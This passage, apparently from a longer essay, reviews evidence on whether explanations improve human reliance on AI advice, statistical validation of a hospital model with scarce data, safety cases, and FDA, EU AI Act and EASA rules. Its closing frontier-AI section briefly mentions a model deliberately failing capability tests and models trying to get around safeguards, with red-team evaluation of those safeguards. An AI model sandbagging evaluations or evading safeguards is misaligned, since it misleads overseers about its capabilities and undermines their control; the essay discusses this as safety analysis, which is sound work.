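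Buijsman blames the poor result on people's reluctance to follow the AI. That would explain why accuracy didn't rise much, but not why it fell. If the AI had been right about 86% of the reviews people saw, and they had switched at random in 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen to about 64%. The reviews in the experiment probably included unusually many of the AI's mistakes. Researchers often arrange this to see how people respond to bad advice. In *Dissenting Explanations*, for instance, the model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews. Such experiments are good for comparing kinds of advice, but they don't measure how much people would gain from the same AI in ordinary use.

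Telling people how accurate a model is may not change their behaviour much. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time if they had heard that it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they had heard 60%. Experience made a somewhat larger difference. Halfway through, participants learned how well the model had done so far. Agreement then settled at about 75% if it had been right 55% of the time, and at 85% to 90% if it had always been right. (Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, because people and models often reach the same answer separately.)

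Professionals have trouble too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications and judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applicants were real people who had taken a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how good it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and he left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

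Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also did better on a score that combined correctness with confidence. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can make people less attentive. But the difference in plain accuracy was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. He doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate, partly because the groups also read different descriptions of their AI, such as whether it had performed "well" or "very well".

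Collins points to a much larger gap. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice, so their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

### What explanations add

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps were meant to help clinicians notice the bias, but the difference they made was small enough to be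 due to chance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which saliency maps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

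Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected how often people took correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people accept more correct advice but resist wrong advice less well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

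A study that shows people only correct advice can make explanations look better than they are, because anything that makes people follow the advice more often also improves their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but all the advice in the study was correct.

Some kinds of information seem to help people tell when a model is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment with fake hotel reviews. People who knew the model's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw heat maps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited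 sources, which readers can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern, though only as a correlation. People who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to trust it more, and people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less.

Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. He also thinks the disappointing results are weak evidence about real understanding, because people who saw typical explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do. If so, those explanations didn't give people an understanding they could use. This is a reasonable defence of explanation as a goal, but it doesn't help a hospital choose among the explanation tools now on sale.

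The way these studies count mistakes is also a problem. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that a model is more likely to be right than she is, follows it, and the model turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this overreliance, although, as Hullman points out, she made the best decision she could. A doctor who always followed a model that was right 98% of the time would follow all of its mistakes, but might still do better than a colleague who resisted half of them. Rarely overriding wrong advice is bad only if people could have recognised that the advice was wrong.

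### Keeping decisions explainable when the model is not

Buijsman uses these studies to argue that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good outcomes. A model usually works alongside people, who may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. People also need to correct mistakes afterwards. Someone has to know the reasoning behind a decision to dispute it, and developers who don't know why a model failed will find it hard to repair. He also thinks that, regardless of outcomes, people have a right to be heard and to understand decisions that shape their lives.

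He admits that if an opaque system still leads to better outcomes once all this is counted, nobody can object to it on those grounds. Defenders of tested reliability could add that the simplest way to improve accuracy in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have been to leave out the recruiters, as Collins recommends for simple prediction tasks. But that AI was as accurate in use as its description claimed. If Model B worked alone on scans from the new clinic, nobody would be there to notice the patients it missed.

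Buijsman doesn't conclude that people should avoid opaque models until better explanations exist. He proposes giving them jobs in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. He describes three such arrangements:

- A system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on test results she understands.
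- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flags a scan, the patient goes for further tests.
- A health insurer lets an AI approve straightforward claims. An employee examines every other claim without the AI's help and can explain any rejection.

Under these arrangements, nobody has to approve or overrule an answer they cannot assess, but the protection against a hidden shortcut differs. The insurer's customers are fairly safe, since a mistaken approval costs the company money and a person reviews every possible rejection. In the sepsis system, a doctor can explain the tests she ordered but might never learn that the AI had failed to suggest a test the patient needed.

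How well the screening arrangement works depends on what the AI replaces. Suppose each radiologist finds 85% of cancers and their misses are independent, so two radiologists together find about 98%. If Model B replaced one of them, the other would still read every scan, but she and the model together would find only 85% at the new clinic. The hospital would miss more cancers than before, even though the radiologist could explain every decision she made. Buijsman's proposal protects people's ability to question decisions, but the hospital would still need evidence that the model works where it is used.

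### Explanations and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi apply a strict condition when they deny that explanations add to a user's own trust. An explanation must help justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, and that belief must lead the user to monitor the system less. But a doctor usually consults an explanation when she is unsure about an output, and consulting it is itself a form of monitoring.

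They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer lie far from the lesion, and the dermatologist rejects the answer. The explanation makes the doctor and the AI more reliable together, but it gives the doctor no reason to check the AI less. The example assumes that the explanation is faithful and that doctors can use it to detect errors, which the biased-model trial gives some reason to doubt.

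They also argue that people don't need explanations to judge whether an AI is reliable, because they can test it. An explanation might help developers find a fault, but tests of the repaired model would then be the reason to trust it. This is right if the tests cover the cases that matter. But if the hospital had proof that nothing in the corner of an image affects Model A's score, it could check less for unfamiliar markers before it had any test results from the new clinic. The proof would therefore meet their condition for one kind of failure.

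*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who thinks critically about it, while trusting a system, on Nguyen's account, means no longer questioning it. Doctors who come to trust a model may therefore stop reading the explanations meant to keep them alert.

A person can still hold the two attitudes at different times. Nguyen's climber can inspect her rope carefully in the morning and trust it in the afternoon. This works less well with a model that changes after the inspection, or with patients who differ from those the inspectors had in mind. The paper also suggests having different people do the questioning and the trusting. An engineer could study explanations of Model A, look for shortcuts and repeat the work after each update. Doctors could then use the model without examining every output, relying on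 the engineer to keep questioning it.

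## Making high-stakes decisions when test data are scarce

An engineer needs time and cases to keep questioning a model, and both may be scarce in an emergency. Suppose a new lung disease reaches the hospital and its beds start to fill. A supplier offers a model that predicts from a patient's scan whether the patient can safely go home. The hospital has records of 300 past patients whom the model would have classified as safe to send home, and all of them recovered without treatment. Should the hospital start using the model?

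Let each patient correctly sent home gain the hospital 1 unit, roughly the value of a free bed, and let each patient wrongly sent home cost 1,000. If the model is wrong about a fraction p of the patients it sends home, its average benefit per patient, compared with keeping everyone in, is:

(1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p

This is positive only if the failure rate p is below about one in 1,000. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, ten times that limit. The hospital would need about 3,000 such cases.

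It also has to consider what it would do without the model. Suppose its doctors, who have never seen this disease either, sent home 300 similar patients, and three of them turned out to need treatment. With a uniform prior, the chance of a mistake about the next patient is 1/302 for the model and 4/302 for the doctors. The table gives the average result per patient, first if a free bed is worth 1 unit and then if it is worth 10, as it might be at the height of the outbreak.

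| Choice | Chance of a mistake | Result if a bed is worth 1 | Result if a bed is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone in | none | 0 | 0 |
| Let the model decide | 0.33% | −2.3 | +6.7 |
| Let the doctors decide | 1.3% | −12.3 | −3.4 |

While beds are plentiful, the hospital should keep everyone in. When a bed is worth 10 units, the model only has to fail less than about once in 100 uses, and 300 cases without a failure are just about enough to show that. If the hospital is full and has to send some patients home, the model looks better than the doctors in both columns. The evidence is thin, since two equally good methods would split three mistakes this unevenly about a quarter of the time. But the hospital has to choose one of them, and the doctors' judgement is no better tested than the model.

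These averages depend on the uniform prior. With that prior and a bed worth 1 unit, the model would break even after about 1,000 clean cases, but the hospital would need the 3,000 to be 95% confident that it does. The model could break even now if the hospital had other evidence equivalent to about 700 clean cases, perhaps from a very similar disease.

As long as a bed is worth 1 unit, waiting for the other 2,700 cases would lose at most 2,700 units, which is less than the loss from three failures. If the model fails once in 200 uses, using it on those patients would send home 13 or 14 people who needed treatment. Waiting is therefore the cautious choice until beds run short. But it may not settle whether the model is reliable enough, because even a model that fails once in 3,000 uses, three times better than it needs to be, has only a 41% chance of getting through another 2,700 cases without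 a mistake.

Ten hospitals with 300 cases each could pool them to reach 3,000 much sooner than any one of them could alone, and would also test the model in ten places. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) proposes publicly funded data collections for testing AI, which could make such pooling routine.

### Giving the model a smaller job

The hospital could use the model only for familiar kinds of patient. If 250 of the 300 cases were adults under 65, it could exclude children and older people. This avoids the risk from untested groups but doesn't improve the evidence about younger adults. The upper limit on the failure rate for younger adults is slightly higher, at 1.2%, because it is based on only 250 cases. Staff would also need to recognise unfamiliar cases. They can easily check someone's age, but a patient with a new strain of the virus may look like all the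 others.

The model could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it would wrongly send home five patients in 1,000, and it declines to judge 200 of them. The failure rate on the other 800 would fall to one in 1,000 only if those 200 included 84% of the mistakes. The hospital can't check this on its 300 patients, because the model made no mistakes about them. The hospital would need records from a related disease on which the model sometimes fails. Declining also gives little protection against a shortcut, since Model B could be just as confident in its answers about patients from the new clinic.

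As a second reader, the model would only have to catch the doctors' mistakes. Suppose the hospital sends a patient home only if both a doctor and the model clear the patient. If doctors wrongly send home one patient in 100, the model has to flag about 90% of those cases to reduce the rate to one in 1,000. The only direct evidence of whether it can is the doctors' three mistakes. Even if the model flagged all three, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 63% of such mistakes. This arrangement, which resembles the roles Buijsman proposes, fails if the model misses the same cases as the doctors or if doctors become careless because they rely on it. Each false alarm also keeps a healthy patient in the hospital.

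The hospital could also reduce the harm from mistakes. If a nurse phones every patient the next morning and can bring them back, a failure might do 20 units of harm instead of 1,000. The model would then be worth using if it failed less than once in 21 uses, and about 60 cases without a failure are enough to show that. The hospital could start at once and collect more outcomes as it went. It would need evidence that the calls identify patients who are getting worse in time. If people with this disease can deteriorate within hours or without feeling ill, the decision to send them home isn't really reversible. Monitoring also does little about a fault that affects many patients on the same day.

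Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel sort AI systems by whether they are valid, meaning reliable and consistent, and whether they are explainable. They would keep explainable but unvalidated systems out of high-stakes work and try them in sandboxes, controlled trials with lighter rules. The outbreak shows that validity depends on the stakes, since the same 300 cases are ample when a failure means a loss of 20 units and far too few when it means a loss of 1,000.

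### When an explanation would change the decision

The hospital could also look for structural evidence. Suppose engineers find that the model depends heavily on whether technicians used a portable scanner. The sickest past patients were too ill to leave their beds, so technicians brought the portable scanner to them. The hospital is about to open a scanning room for everyone with the disease, so new scans won't contain this clue. The model would then probably send home people who need treatment. This finding should stop the hospital from using the model despite its perfect record, and engineers could confirm it by scanning a few dozen patients on both machines.

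Before paying for such an investigation, the hospital can estimate whether the result could change its decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model relies on a cue of this kind and will fail once in 50 uses in the new room. Otherwise, it will fail once in 10,000. Either kind of model could have passed the 300 tests, because the cue worked for those patients. With a bed worth 1 unit, a sound model gains about 0.9 units per patient and an unsound one loses about 19, so the average result of using the model is:

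0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−19) ≈ −3.1

The hospital should therefore keep everyone in. Now suppose it can run a structural check that clears 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. If it uses the model only when the check clears it, the average result becomes:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−19) ≈ +0.27

The check is worth 270 units for every 1,000 patients. A weaker check that cleared half of the unsound models would be worth nothing, because the hospital would lose by using the model even after a clean result, and so would keep every patient in hospital whatever the check found. In this example, a check has to catch at least 83% of unsound models to make any difference. An unfaithful explanation has the same problem, and could do harm if the hospital mistook it for a good check.

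A faithful explanation can also be useless if nobody can act on it. Suppose the software highlights a faint shadow at the base of one lung as the reason for keeping a patient in hospital. A doctor could judge whether that was a good reason if the disease were familiar, but early in an outbreak nobody yet knows which signs matter. At that stage, explanations are better at exposing bad cues than at confirming good ones, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can still see that the type of scanner is a bad reason to keep someone in hospital.

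Schmidt and Blatt accept that people may sometimes do without an explanation if getting one would be too demanding given the benefits. That seems right for the version with the nurse's phone calls, where a few weeks' delay could do more harm than the mistakes an investigation would prevent.

### Safety cases

By this stage the hospital has a test record, some limits on the model's use, a plan for phone calls and perhaps a structural check. It needs a way to judge whether, together, these are enough. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

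A safety case starts with a precise claim. The hospital's might be that this version of the model will cause serious harm to fewer than one in 1,000 adults under 65 whom it sends home over the next three months. The argument then divides this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model wrongly sends home fewer than 1% of these patients, as the 300 clean cases suggest.
- The nurses' calls find at least 90% of those patients in time, which the hospital could test in a short trial.
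- The new scanning room does not change the model's answers, which engineers could check by scanning some patients on both machines.
- Someone will notice and stop the model if the disease or the patients change.

Writing the argument out this way shows that the 300 cases support only the first claim. It also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

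A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard behind the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their job was to look for hazards that the flight record might not reveal, but they had relied on that record instead.

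### Medical devices in the United States

A supplier selling the hospital's model in the United States would have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's fullest advice on AI is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that makes recommendations rather than rules. The FDA decides what testing a device needs according to its risk, so no single number of cases is enough for every device. The draft recommends that makers validate the model's performance, monitor it after sale, and collect evidence on whether it benefits people of different races, sexes and ages similarly. It encourages them to consult the agency early if they plan to use new validation methods, as a maker with only 300 cases might.

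The draft's recommendations on explanation are less demanding. Makers should describe the model and how they developed it, and the draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of these facts for users. This is mostly what the ICO would call process-based explanation. The hospital could learn from it which clinics supplied the scans, but not why the model recommends sending a particular patient home.

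Some devices need less new evidence because they resemble older ones. Under a route called 510(k), the FDA can find an AI device substantially equivalent to a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, among other conditions. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about judging how similar two programs are apply here. A model that can learn a shortcut also arguably raises a different question of safety and effectiveness.

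The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) also lets a maker describe future changes, and how it will test them, when it first applies. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each, although other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In an outbreak, a supplier could retrain the model every month as new cases arrived. But if the testing method the FDA approved leaves out some kind of patient, every update will have the same gap.

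In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product on weaker evidence if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its known risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. This resembles the hospital's comparison between the model and its doctors. The FDA relaxed its requirements too far in March 2020, when it let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without reviewing them first. Many of the tests performed poorly, and the agency tightened the policy in May. Two of its officials later called the March policy flawed.

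In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach and wants it to guide how much evidence makers have to provide. A model that sends patients home by itself would rank higher on these two scales than one that advises a doctor.

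These policies are still changing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An FDA agenda puts the final version of the 2025 draft on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical models as high-risk. Under *Article 9* of the Act, makers must test these systems before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. They must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". A maker that had set a threshold of fewer than one failure in 1,000 could not change it to one in 100 after seeing that it had only 300 test cases. But the article gives no figures, so the maker might choose one in 100 from the start and argue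 that it was suitable.

Article 9 covers known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and makers must also consider risks found through monitoring after sale. A shortcut that nobody had reason to suspect could therefore pass the first assessment, but the maker would have to deal with it once it was found.

The Act is more demanding than the FDA's draft about what users must be able to understand. *Article 13* (European Commission) requires enough transparency for a hospital to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Information that helps explain individual outputs is required only "where applicable". *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the opacity of some AI systems as a reason for these duties. According to the European Commission's overview of the law,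 *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision. A supplier could probably comply by stating the model's limits clearly, without explaining each answer.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, the later date covers most medical devices that use AI. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Europe's existing law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

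Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and the rest are still in development. For now, suppliers have no official standard for deciding whether 300 cases are enough.

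The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to stop applying the Act directly to these devices and to regulate their AI through medical device law instead. National governments wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe, an industry association, says their position prevailed. The association now hopes to end the Act's direct application through a revision of the device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against such a change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

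### Aviation

Because aviation authorities require failure rates too low to measure by testing, they also examine how developers build aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard, developers of the most critical programs trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise all of that code. These checks don't work well for a neural network, because what it has learned is in its weights. Testing it on a single input may run every line of its code and still show almost nothing about how it will handle other inputs.

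The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 to deal with this. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act alone. A developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work, such as altitude, weather and lighting. The developer then shows that the training and test data cover that range, estimates how much worse the system might perform on new data, and checks that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output. The system also has to detect when conditions fall outside its domain.

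This deals with missing kinds of case more directly than the FDA's draft or the AI Act, because a gap in the data leaves the application incomplete even if the average score is good. However, it relies on people knowing the range of conditions in advance. Engineers can list the conditions around a runway fairly completely, but the hospital could not yet do the same for patients with a disease that appeared last month.

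EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who will use them. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to work out why a system behaved as it did, while a pilot needs something brief enough to use in flight. EASA accepts that it may be impossible to explain a network fully, and in that case asks for other protection against the remaining risk, such as a conventional backup. In November 2025, it proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications, again only for systems that assist or work with people.

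A mathematical proof can sometimes replace a huge number of tests. In 2017, researchers at Stanford studied 45 experimental neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved that some networks would follow certain safety rules for every input in a given range, and found an input that made one network break a rule. Each network took only five numbers as input and had only 300 artificial neurons. A similar proof about the hospital's model would have to cover millions of pixels, and someone would first have to define mathematically what a dangerous scan looks like.

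Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the authorities must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. Most of these requirements don't apply to aircraft directly.

### Frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can't safely run the test that matters most, which is to release a model and see whether someone uses it to attack a power grid. Some have turned to safety cases instead. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, calls for a safety case to be reviewed before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous levels of capability.

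In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute and outside researchers published a template for the simplest kind of case, which argues that a model can't cause a particular harm. For cyberattacks, the developer lists the ways someone could use the model to do serious damage and works out what the model would have to contribute to each. The developer then designs easier tasks that any model capable of the real attacks should manage. If the model fails these tasks even when experts try hard to help it succeed, it probably can't do what the real attacks require.

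This is an efficient use of limited testing, because a model's failure at one easy task is evidence that it would fail at many difficult attacks. The argument is unsound if the developer overlooks a way of causing harm or if the experts don't elicit the model's best performance. A model that recognised the test might also fail on purpose, and its score would then look like evidence of safety.

Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm stop working as models improve. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. Researchers from the institute and elsewhere sketched such an argument in 2025. A red team attacks the safeguards by making the model behave as harmfully as possible, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. Because the red team tries to cause rare failures deliberately, the developer doesn't have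 to wait for them to happen by chance. The result is reassuring only if the red team is at least as good at evading the safeguards as the model would be.

Neither argument requires anyone to explain how the model works. Interpretability research could strengthen both, for instance by revealing that a model was deliberately failing a task, but developers currently rely mainly on behavioural evidence. They ask for less explanation than EASA does, even though they understand their systems less well than engineers understand most aircraft software.

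The three fields also differ in who can reject an argument. The FDA and EASA can refuse approval, whereas the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with their developers. METR could publicly criticise one of Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases, but it could not stop the company from releasing a model.

The EU has more power over these developers. It offers them a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models report to the EU's AI Office on why they consider the risks acceptable. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet asked for official standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, so the office had none to judge those reports against.
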